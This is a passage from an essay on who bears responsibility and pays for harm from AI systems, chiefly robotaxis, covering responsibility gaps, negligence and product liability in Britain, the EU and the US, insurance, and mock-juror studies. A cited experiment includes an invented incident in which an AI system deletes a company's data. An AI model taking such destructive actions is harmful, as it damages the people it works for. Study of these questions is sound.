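A small operator still depends heavily on luck, because one company could easily have no deaths in a year when an equally careful one has three. Luck hardly matters for a large operator, whose total deaths give the public a rough measure of how safe its cars are. By comparison, a single driver's clean record is weak evidence of how carefully he drives.

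The role of luck does not shrink in the same way for the victims. Suppose 10 million people ride in the fleet's cars or encounter them on the street. Each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying in an average year, 0.8 in 100,000 in a good one and 1.2 in a bad one. None of them can tell from the steady total who will die. Averaging helps the operator, whose lucky and unlucky trips cancel out over the year, but it does nothing for the person killed on one of those trips.

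These figures assume that deaths are independent, but shared software flaws make them correlated. Suppose that ordinary errors kill 50 people a year, and that a hidden flaw kills 500 more in one year out of ten. The average is still 100 deaths a year. In most years the operator has about 50 deaths and looks twice as safe as it is, and then in one year it has about 550. Two companies with the same flaw and the same standards of care could have very different reputations because only one of them had experienced the triggering event. Shared flaws therefore bring back some of the luck that a large operator's size had removed.

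Some of the driver's luck may also pass to the company's employees. A mechanic who forgets to tighten a wheel is in much the same position as the man with the unchecked brakes. An engineer's mistake can affect thousands of cars, so it is more likely than a driver's to hurt someone, but a colleague's test may also catch it before it does any harm.

### Is it worse to know that people will die?

A driver can expect to get home without killing anyone, while the operator of a large fleet knows that its cars will kill about 100 people this year. The operator might seem more blameworthy for knowing this. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gives statistical knowledge little weight. He writes that knowing 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible for one. He is right that the operator can't tell from a total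 which trip will go wrong, but it can take precautions without knowing that.

Still, an operator can't be blameworthy just because it is nearly certain that its fleet will kill someone. If the fleet were split among 1,000 small companies, each would expect a tenth of a death per year. Each company would probably kill nobody, but about 100 people would still die. If foreseeing the total were itself wrong, breaking up the company would remove the wrong without saving anyone. Governments also foresee tens of thousands of deaths when they let people drive, and few would call them culpable for that alone.

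Foresight does change how much care the operator owes. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, a software improvement that cuts the fleet's deaths by 1 per cent is worth £2 million a year. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year at the average American death rate, an equal improvement is worth about £3 a year. The operator's £2 million would pay for a team of engineers, while £3 would buy a driver almost nothing useful, so an operator can be negligent for omitting precautions that nobody could expect of a driver. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who want to limit manufacturers' liability, make an exception for cases like the Ford Pinto, which they say was sold with major defects that its maker knew about but thought too expensive to fix.

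An operator that leaves out such a precaution can't plead bad luck either. Nagel's paradox arises because the harm a driver causes can differ so much from the risk he chose to take that we judge him differently depending on which we consider. For a large fleet with independent errors, the total harm is almost exactly what the operator chose to risk, so the two judgments are nearly the same.

### When there is nobody to blame

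If the operator took every reasonable precaution, there may be nobody to blame for a death. Matthias named this the responsibility gap. He starts from the usual rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that learns fits neither case. One of his examples is a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The parents could not have expected it to gallop, and the manufacturer never programmed it to. Another is a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias considers this the best they could do, so he thinks nobody can justly blame them when a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis.

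Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the same worry to autonomous weapons. If one commits what would normally be a war crime, he argues, it is unfair to blame the people who designed it or the officer who sent it, and pointless to blame the machine. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it. The argument doesn't transfer easily to roads, because people consider driving permissible even though some deaths have no culprit, such as when a child runs out in front of a careful driver.

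Köhler (2020), in *Responsible AI?*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. He compares machines to a dog whose owner, Jackson, orders it to destroy a neighbour's furniture. The dog decides which cushion to tear first, but it didn't choose the task, so Jackson is responsible. Köhler thinks that machines likewise choose only the means to goals people set, which leaves their users, designers or manufacturers responsible. But Jackson wanted the furniture destroyed, whereas a robotaxi's operator doesn't want it to hit a pedestrian. A closer comparison is a well-trained guide dog that bites a stranger for no apparent reason. Its owner may have to pay compensation, but it is much less clear that she deserves blame.

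As Danaher summarises it, Daniel Tigard's argument in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* is that either responsibility for the harm leads back to some person, who can then answer for it, or it does not, in which case demanding that somebody answer is a mistake and nothing is missing. Kiener similarly argues that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. No one is responsible for the movements of the planets, but nobody calls that a gap. Whether a system error leaves a gap therefore depends on whether its victims need someone to be responsible. Marc Champagne thinks this need is part of the idea of a gap. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, he replies to a philosopher who accepts that robots create gaps but thinks they may be harmless. Champagne argues that a responsibility gap that troubles no one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers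 no one.

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. His argument concerns *tragic choices*, in which a person can't meet one serious obligation without failing another. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator may feel guilty for years whichever patient she chooses, and other people may blame her unfairly. If a machine makes the choice, nobody has to bear that guilt or blame, provided people don't look for a human to blame instead. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who hand such a decision to a machine remain as responsible for the result as if they had made the decision themselves. Danaher answers that delegating can be entirely justified even when every option open to the machine would leave someone with a grievance. He concedes that companies might call a decision tragic just to escape responsibility, and wants them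 to justify delegation openly beforehand.

Even if Danaher is right, few system errors are tragic choices. A robotaxi's failure to detect a pedestrian involves no trade-off between her life and anything else. Deploying such cars, knowing that they will kill some people whom human drivers would not have killed, is closer to a tragic choice, but companies and regulators make that choice themselves.

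### What do victims lose?

Danaher describes a European Commission report that distinguishes several problems that may arise after a machine harms someone, including having no one to account for the harm publicly, no one to blame and no one to pay. People who did nothing wrong can pay compensation, but an explanation or an apology usually means more from someone who was involved.

Kiener argues that people can owe an answer even when they deserve no blame. On his view, anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it to the victims. Williams's lorry driver should therefore speak to the child's parents if they ask, even if they already know that he drove carefully. It may be enough to say that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. He would insult them if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

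When software drives the lorry, Kiener finds too many people who owe an answer. In one of his examples, Carol's software speeds up when fog seems to clear, and Dan has fitted economical tyres that grip less well on wet roads. The vehicle skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, and in a real case so might dozens of testers, designers and safety consultants. The victims can't realistically hear from all of them, and singling out one would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that somebody suitable should volunteer. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens had proposed something similar for military robots, a "blank check" by which a person of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does.

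A senior executive at a robotaxi company could do this, and could promise changes that no lorry driver could make. But she would not have been there when the child died, and she would be apologising for the company's tenth or hundredth death. The parents might reasonably doubt that the death meant to her what it would have meant to the driver. On the other hand, no driver would have to live with having killed their child.

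Human drivers often fail to answer for what they do, too. Many families of pedestrians killed in hit-and-run crashes presumably never get an explanation or an apology. A company is easier to find than a driver who fled, and investigators can discover what happened inside its systems, as the NTSB did when it traced the Austin school bus incident to a human assistant's wrong answer.

Some families may find it easier to have nobody to blame. Keating quotes Rousseau's remark that "the nature of things does not madden us, only ill will does", but he uses it to distinguish natural misfortune from harm caused by human activity, which people can have good reason to resent. Parents can think of a system error as like a lightning strike only if they have reason to believe that the company took proper care. Until somebody explains what went wrong, they can't know whether anyone is to blame.

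## Who pays for residual harm under present law?

To get compensation, a person injured by a driverless car usually has to prove that somebody was careless, under negligence law, or that the car or its software was defective, under product liability law. If she can prove neither, the cost stays with her, her health insurer or the public health service. The *residual bearer* is whoever bears the cost of residual harm under a given rule. Changing the rule can change the residual bearer without making anyone more careful.

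### Negligence and strict liability

The American judge Learned Hand gave negligence its best-known formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sank. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L), or B < PL. If a crash has a 1-in-10,000 chance and would do $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $100. Omitting a precaution that would prevent the crash is then negligent if the precaution costs $30, but not if it costs $130.

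Most precautions reduce a danger without removing it, so it is useful to compare what a precaution costs with the harm it prevents. Suppose a robotaxi would cause expected harm of 100 a year without precautions. Basic precautions cost 30 and reduce the harm to 20. Further precautions cost another 25 and reduce it to 5. The maker must take the basic precautions, which prevent 80 of harm for 30, but need not take the further ones, which would prevent only 15 for 25. The remaining 20 is residual harm.

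Under *strict liability*, the maker must pay for the harm its cars cause even if it took due care. The table shows what each level of precaution would cost the maker under the two rules.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total | Maker's cost under negligence | Maker's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
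| Basic and further | 55 | 5 | 60 | 55 | 60 |

A maker minimizing its own costs takes the basic precautions under either rule. Under negligence it pays 30 and the victims bear 20, while under strict liability it pays the whole 50. The economist Steven Shavell made this comparison in general form in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If courts set the standard of care correctly, both rules produce the same care, but they give injurers different reasons to limit how much they engage in the activity.

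Suppose each robotaxi earns 45 a year before these costs. Under negligence, the maker spends 30 and keeps 15, so it runs the car. Victims lose 20, which is more than the maker keeps, so the car does slightly more harm than good. Under strict liability, the maker would lose 5 on every car and would not run it. This is an improvement only if nothing more dangerous replaces the car. If passengers switch to taxis whose careful human drivers leave victims with 60 of residual harm, and those drivers are liable only for negligence, then imposing strict liability on robotaxis alone makes the roads more dangerous.

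Shavell's conclusion also depends on who the victims are. Passengers who knew exactly how risky a robotaxi was would pay less to ride in a dangerous one, so its maker would lose money through residual harm even under negligence. But pedestrians pay no fare, and real passengers seldom know the risk. A weakness of strict liability is that people who expect full compensation have less financial reason to limit their own exposure to risk. This probably matters little for serious injuries, since few people would regard money as full compensation for losing a leg.

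The rules also give the maker different incentives to do research. If it found a way to provide the further precautions for 10 instead of 25, its total cost under strict liability would fall from 50 to 45. Under negligence, its cost would rise from 30 to 40, because a court would expect it to take a precaution that prevents 15 of harm for 10. A maker liable only for negligence can therefore be better off not looking for cheap improvements, unless competition or regulators push it to.

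The calculation assumes that courts know what precautions cost and what they achieve. A judge can see that nobody was aboard a barge, but for driving software the court would have to decide whether another six months of testing would have been worth the money, and the maker has most of the evidence.

### Why strict product liability still needs a defect

Lawyers call product liability strict because the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but she must still prove that the product was defective. Liability is strict in substance for a *manufacturing defect*, in which one item differs from its design. A maker has to pay for harm caused by a badly cast wheel even if its factory has excellent quality control. Software rarely has this kind of defect, because every car in the fleet runs the same code. When the software misreads a scene, the complaint is usually about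 its design.

American courts judge designs mainly by two tests. Under the *risk-utility* test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury at an acceptable cost. This test is very close to the Hand formula. In the worked example, a robotaxi with only the basic precautions isn't defective, because the safer design costs 25 and prevents only 15 of harm. The victims bear the remaining 20 of harm, as they would under negligence.

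Under the *consumer expectations* test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 has a similar test, based on the safety that "persons generally are entitled to expect". What people are entitled to expect of a driverless car is hard to determine, and a barrister asked in Crown Office Chambers' *How will the new era of driverless vehicles impact the law* (2021) whether even judges would know.

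Whether a court finds a driverless car defective depends largely on whether it considers the single mistake or the car's whole record. Nobody expects a car to drive into the back of a bus in daylight, so a court that considers only the mistake will probably find a defect. But people might reasonably expect only that a driverless car will crash much less often than a human driver. If the court considers the whole record, a car with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes can hit the bus and still be as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. Even then, the car can be defective under the risk-utility test if a cheap software change would have prevented the collision.

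English judges have disagreed about the same problem in medicine. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before Britain screened blood for the virus. The judge held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, whether or not the authority could have avoided the infections. Under that approach, the supplier bears the residual harm. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), about an artificial hip that broke, another judge held that the feasibility and cost of a safer design could matter, which moves the test back towards negligence.

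Makers also have a *state-of-the-art defence*, which frees them from liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The blood authority could not use it because doctors already knew that some blood carried the virus, even though they couldn't tell which bags. By the same reasoning, a maker that knows its diagnostic system will miss some tumours should not be able to use the defence by arguing that it could not have predicted which ones. The defence better fits a flaw that no existing test would have revealed.

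Software complicates the defence because a maker can update it after sale. If researchers discover a flaw in June and the maker could correct every car in July, it seems odd to judge a crash in August by what anyone knew when the car left the factory. A British review of product liability will consider whether to amend the defence for this reason, according to the law firm Freshfields.

### The law in Britain

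In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a statement on who is liable under English law when AI causes unintended harm. It is not binding, but English judges adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. The Taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with such harm without special rules for AI. Which of the companies that build and use a system pays will usually depend on their contracts, while people outside those contracts will usually have to claim in negligence.

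When no one is at fault and strict product liability does not apply, the victim bears the residual harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce as saying that in such cases "the risk of harm lies where it falls". Product liability is a narrow exception, because the 1987 Act generally covers AI only when it forms part of a physical product. It covers a robotaxi's software, but probably not a diagnostic program that a hospital uses over the internet.

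The Taskforce also considered it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This could help many victims, since a robotaxi company can foresee that its cars will sometimes fail to detect a pedestrian. But a victim who sues in negligence must also show that the company took too little care, which she can't do after a true system error.

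Hospital patients may have a better claim. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, another law firm's summary, describes the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. Because a hospital can't delegate its duty to keep patients safe, the trust could be liable for harm from a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps. It could then seek a contribution from the developer. How far this protects patients depends on what a court regards as a fault in the tool, since even a tool that performs as well as its makers promised will miss some cancers.

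The scope of negligence can also expand as AI improves. The Taskforce thought a professional might be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it, and gave the example of a radiologist who misses a cancer that an AI system could have found. Missing such a cancer may therefore become a doctor's fault even if it is nobody's fault today. The Taskforce also thought a developer might be more likely to owe users a duty of care if it issues updates to remove dangers, which could discourage developers from issuing them. A&O Shearman considers this disincentive weaker than it looks, since a developer that withholds an update risks breaching a duty it already has and makes injuries more likely.

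For road accidents, Parliament had already replaced much of this with a simpler rule. Morgan writes in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that ordinary British motor claims combine negligence with compulsory insurance, and that courts expect so much of drivers that the standard can come close to strict liability. When software drives, the victim has no negligent driver to sue. Under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the people inside, without proof of negligence or a defect.

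The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the maker if the software was defective. If a careful maker's sound software made a rare mistake, the insurer has no such claim and bears the cost itself. Insurers pass their costs on through premiums, so the owners of automated cars as a group pay for the residual harm from these errors. A robotaxi operator would in turn recover its premiums through fares.

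The Act applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves, so it does not cover a car whose driver is supposed to supervise the software. An injured person's own carelessness reduces the payment. The vehicle must also have "caused" the accident, and the Act does not fully define "caused". If a child runs out too late for any driver to stop, an insurer could argue that the child caused the collision. If a court agreed, the child's family would bear the residual harm, as they would if an ordinary driver had hit the child.

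A later statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, deals mainly with safety approval and criminal responsibility. According to the think tank interface, the person in the driving seat will not be criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and the company behind the system will be responsible for such offences instead.

Pure software may soon be subject to product liability too. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is consulting on the change in *Product liability* from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products, clarify what makes a product defective, and let courts presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. It would keep the existing defences with some updates, and expects to make final recommendations in late 2027. The changes would help patients who can't prove what went wrong inside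 a program, but the maker could still rebut the presumption by showing that the program was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

### The law in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already makes the change that the Law Commission proposes. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is built into a car or runs in the cloud. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, so for years similar cars may be subject to different liability rules.

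An injured person must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if a company refuses, if the product breached mandatory safety rules, or if the injury came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A robotaxi that drives into the back of a bus might well count as an obvious malfunction. Its maker would then have to prove that the car was not defective. It might point to the car's overall record, but it is not yet clear whether courts will accept that evidence.

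The directive also covers errors that develop after sale. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that a maker can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a needed security update, for as long as it controls the software. This makes it harder for a company to excuse an old flaw by pointing to the date it sold the car.

The state-of-the-art defence remains, but countries can depart from it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the 27 member states, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. If a car has a defect that nobody could have discovered, its maker will bear the cost in Finland, but the victim will usually bear it in Germany.

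Governments have been slow to put the directive into national law, which they must do by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five, including Spain, with no known progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, but by 4 December the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament. The delay matters because a directive does not by itself bind private companies, so an injured person can't sue a software company under the directive alone. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

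It also excludes purely financial losses, though it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who bear the losses if the bank's AI agent loses their money. Someone rejected for five jobs by the same faulty screening program would likewise need another legal ground for a claim, such as discrimination law.

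A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more kinds of harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made evidence easier to obtain and causation easier to prove, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive executive summary* describes it as fault-based. It would have helped victims of carelessness who could not prove their case, but done little for people injured by an error that was nobody's fault.

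Some politicians want to try again. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei argued for new liability rules in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, but *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the centrist parties are divided. A Green MEP told Stanciuc's outlet that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in their house. The comparison works for plainly defective products but is less helpful for a system that fails occasionally yet is safer than what it replaces. No one would justify keeping a faulty charger by saying the alternative explodes more often.

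### The law in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so the outcome depends mostly on state courts and legislatures. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes several routes to compensation besides ordinary negligence, including product liability and strict liability for *abnormally dangerous activities*. These are unusual activities, such as blasting, that remain very risky even when people take reasonable care. Strict liability of this kind would make a company bear the residual harm, but it is unlikely to apply to a robotaxi that crashes less than human drivers.

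The remaining route is an employer's liability for wrongs its employees commit at work, which courts could extend to AI agents. An employer pays even if it hired, trained and supervised the employee carefully. But the employee must have done something wrong, so a court would need a way to decide whether a machine had behaved negligently. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott proposed asking whether a reasonable person would have acted as the machine did. A robotaxi's operator would then have to pay for hitting a pedestrian whom a careful driver would have avoided, even if every engineer had been careful. The pedestrian would bear the loss if a careful driver would have hit her too. Abbott's test would therefore shift the cost of many system errors to companies while leaving the older kind of residual harm with its victims.

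States also differ in how they divide damages when several people are at fault. Most reduce a victim's compensation in proportion to her own fault, and many of these deny her any compensation if her share reaches 50 or 51 per cent. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, traditionally deny her compensation if she was at fault at all. States differ, too, on whether a defendant owes only its own share or may also have to pay the share of a co-defendant who has no money.

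A crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software shows how much money can depend on the rules for dividing damages. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assessed compensatory damages of $129 million for a crash in which a Tesla killed a young woman and injured her boyfriend. The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, and 33 per cent on Tesla. Under Florida's rules, Tesla owed only its share of the compensatory damages, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. If the rest of the compensation must come from an ordinary driver, most of it will probably never be paid.

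Legislators have started to write such rules for AI. A 2026 Colorado law requires courts that find unlawful discrimination in certain automated decisions to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. This rule does not cover harm for which nobody is at fault.

### How robotaxi insurance works

Robotaxi operators, not passengers, provide for claims from a ride by insuring their fleets, setting aside their own money, or both. California requires companies that test or deploy driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages through insurance, a bond or their own funds. A single severe injury can cost more. Fortune reported in 2024 that Cruise had agreed to pay between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its car dragged in San Francisco.

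After a robotaxi crash, insurers work out who was at fault much as they do after any other crash. Since human drivers cause most of the crashes that still injure people in and around Waymo's cars, the claim will often go to a human driver's insurer. This can leave a robotaxi passenger worse off than if the software had been to blame. If a driver with only the minimum insurance rear-ends her robotaxi, the driver's policy may cover a small part of her costs, whereas the operator's policy is much larger.

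If the robotaxi made the mistake, the injured person claims against the operator. The operator could reply that nobody was negligent and that the software had no defect, but it has good reasons to settle, as Uber did with Elaine Herzberg's family. A trial is expensive and attracts publicity, and the claimant's lawyers can demand the company's internal safety records. Operators therefore probably pay for some system errors even though they could have won in court. Victims have no right to a settlement, however, and someone with a minor injury may not find a lawyer willing to pay for an expert on driving software.

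Paying $5 million for each of the large fleet's 100 expected deaths a year would cost $500 million, which is small when spread over the fleet, at about one cent a mile. Insurers worry more about losses arriving together. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns that a single flaw in a widely used system can produce thousands of claims at once. If a hidden flaw concentrates 550 of a decade's 1,000 deaths in one year, the insurer pays $2.75 billion that year and $250 million in an ordinary year. It must hold enough capital for the bad year and will charge for it. A small insurer might fail when its customers most need it.

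### Whom would jurors blame?

A company's settlement offer depends partly on what a jury would do. A juror may feel that the machine was at fault, but an AI system can't be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that blame goes by recruiting 199 Americans online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented incidents involving generative AI. In one, a fraudster used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and in another, an AI system deleted a company's data.

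The experiment had three stages. Participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last stage, participants learned how the law uses fault to set payments and divided the fault once more, while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

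In the first stage, 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. They did so more often when the deploying company had also contributed to the harm. Participants blamed the AI in 37 per cent of answers about the deleted data, but in only 10 per cent of answers about a harmful weight-loss plan, where the company had no part in causing the harm.

When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often moved its share of the blame to the victim or the user. How often they did so depends on where that share should have gone. If the company should have absorbed all of it, 71 of 97 answers, or 73 per cent, shifted some blame to someone else. But a participant who simply scales up the remaining shares until they total 100 will also give the victim and the user a little more. In 26 of 95 answers, or 27 per cent, someone other than the company received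 more blame than this scaling would give them.

Three participants' answers show the difference. In a case about a leaked manuscript, all three first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The table shows their second answers and what each would mean for a victim who lost $100,000 if the user had no money.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Victim receives if the company owes only its share | Victim receives if the company must cover the user's share |
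|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company absorbs the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| All shares scaled up | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Blame moves to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The second participant's answer counts as leakage only on the broader measure, and the third's counts on both. The 73 per cent figure therefore rests on the view that a company should answer for everything its machine does, a moral and legal position that many people don't share. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame, but it may include some random variation. People seldom give identical percentages when they answer the same question twice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task with the option to blame the AI still available.

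The third stage tested whether people adjust their findings to get the result they want. Under some of the rules, a victim who is 50 per cent at fault may receive nothing, while one who is 49 per cent at fault receives about half her loss. Participants who learned of such a threshold rarely crossed it, doing so in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only rules without thresholds. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone, and together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by about 4 percentage points. The few who crossed never gave the money as their reason. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent and gave almost the same explanation as before.

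Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable without tempting jurors to find fault where there was none. A victim could then collect everything owed to her from the company if the user had no money. As the table shows, this would be worth a great deal to some victims. Joint liability would not help when jurors shift the AI's blame to the victim alone, as they did in 23 of the 97 answers. And because it applies only to companies that were careless, it would not cover residual harm.

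Earlier experiments reviewed by Nguyen and colleagues differ on whether people blame human or automated drivers more. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad's team asked participants about cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When both made an error, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. These results can both be true, because the first concerns how people divide blame within one car and the second how they judge one kind of driver against the other. Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more.

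These findings suggest that juries will be hardest on humans who share control with a machine, such as a driver who was supposed to supervise. A robotaxi has no such person, so jurors are left to divide blame between the company and the victim. In other research that Nguyen and colleagues cite, jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. The victims in the four invented accidents had often done something careless, such as ignoring advice to make backups. Jurors would have little reason to blame a robotaxi passenger, but they may find some fault with a pedestrian who crossed in the wrong place.

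## Who ought to pay: users, makers or everyone?

Suppose a robotaxi whose maker took every reasonable precaution hits a careful pedestrian. Under present law she may have to bear the cost herself, but whether she ought to is a separate question. The passenger chose to ride, the company earned the fare, the public has safer streets, and the pedestrian faces less danger than she did from human drivers. Philosophers and lawyers have used each of these facts to argue about who should pay.

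### Should the user carry the risk?

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that choosing to ride in a self-driving car creates some *moral liability to harm*. A person is liable in this sense if, when someone must be harmed, her actions make it fairer that she be harmed than someone else. She need not deserve the harm or have done anything blameworthy. This liability is distinct from legal liability, which is the duty to pay.

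In Kauppinen's main example, Jerry looks after his self-driving car well, but freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit Janey or take Jerry into a ravine. Kauppinen argues that it should choose the ravine. Jerry should have known that using a car might put someone in danger, and he chose to use one despite having reasonable alternatives. He is therefore slightly responsible for someone having to be hurt, which makes him liable to a low degree. Janey is not liable, because sunbathing in a park carries only a negligible risk of forcing such a choice. The car's programmer is a third party, and a third party who can direct the harm towards either of them must direct it towards the one who is liable.

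A human driver in Jerry's position might be allowed to save herself, since morality may not require people to give up their own lives, but a programmer can't use that justification. Because Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance of endangering Janey.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's objection to blaming an unlucky user applies to Jerry too, but Kauppinen replies that bad luck may free him from blame and still leave him liable. Everyday life supports this distinction, since a guest who accidentally breaks a vase usually offers to replace it even if nobody blames her.

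The argument is weaker when the car is very safe, because Kauppinen's conditions require the user to have created a more than negligible risk. At Waymo's rate so far, a five-mile ride has about a 1-in-8-million chance of a crash that injures a pedestrian, compared with about 1 in 580,000 with a human driver. If Janey's contribution to the danger is negligible, a passenger could plausibly say that her own is too. The operator can't say this, because at the same rate a fleet that drives 47 billion miles a year would have about 1,200 such crashes.

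The argument also depends on what the passenger would otherwise have done. If she would have walked, her ride added to the danger on the road, but if she would have driven, it reduced the danger. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) argues that once driverless cars are safer than human drivers and cost about the same, driving oneself will eventually become morally impermissible. If so, someone who has to travel by car and takes a robotaxi has chosen the only permissible option, and it would be odd if that choice made her liable. Kauppinen could answer that many people don't have to travel at all, which is a fair reply to someone trying a new restaurant but not to a blind patient with a hospital appointment in a town without buses. The patient has no reasonable alternative, so Kauppinen's own conditions would excuse her. But a car would have difficulty telling her from the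 diner, so a rule that always favoured bystanders would treat them alike.

Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, agrees that people who choose to ride should probably bear more of the risk than pedestrians, who endanger almost nobody. Berkey would give passengers some credit for choosing the safer vehicle, but only in conflicts with people who drive themselves, and only if everybody had roughly equal access to driverless cars. Otherwise the cars would protect richer people at the expense of poorer ones.

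Many people seem to share the intuition that users bear some responsibility. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants about a car that injures a pedestrian. Neither riders in driverless cars nor passengers in ordinary taxis controlled the vehicle, but participants held the riders more responsible because they expected them to foresee what might happen. This is close to Kauppinen's reasoning, but the expectation may fade as robotaxis become as familiar as taxis.

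### Sharing the cost among all users

Kauppinen's argument is about who should be hurt, not who should pay. If it is fair for Jerry to risk his life to protect Janey, it seems fair for him to contribute to her hospital bill if the car hits her instead. But the bill, unlike the injury, can be divided among many people. Millions of other users took the same small risk as Jerry, so a small payment from each user would match his low degree of liability better than a ruinous bill for him alone.

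Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that users of self-driving cars should pay for the damage together because they take part in a practice that imposes risks and costs on others. They suggest a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on miles travelled. A user's share should not exceed her responsibility for the general risk of using such a car, so it would not depend on whether her own car crashed.

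The payments could be small. Covering the large fleet's deaths at $5 million each would cost a cent a mile, or five cents for a five-mile ride. Payments for injuries would add to this. Even the blind patient could probably afford it, and if she couldn't, a government could exempt her, which is much easier than training a car to recognise her.

The main objection to charging users is that they can't make the software safer. If everybody pays the same rate per mile, customers of safer companies pay part of the costs of a company with dangerous cars. Charging more for riskier cars would solve this, because passengers would switch to cheaper rides unless the company improved its software. But this would work much like charging the company itself.

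### Why makers and operators might owe it

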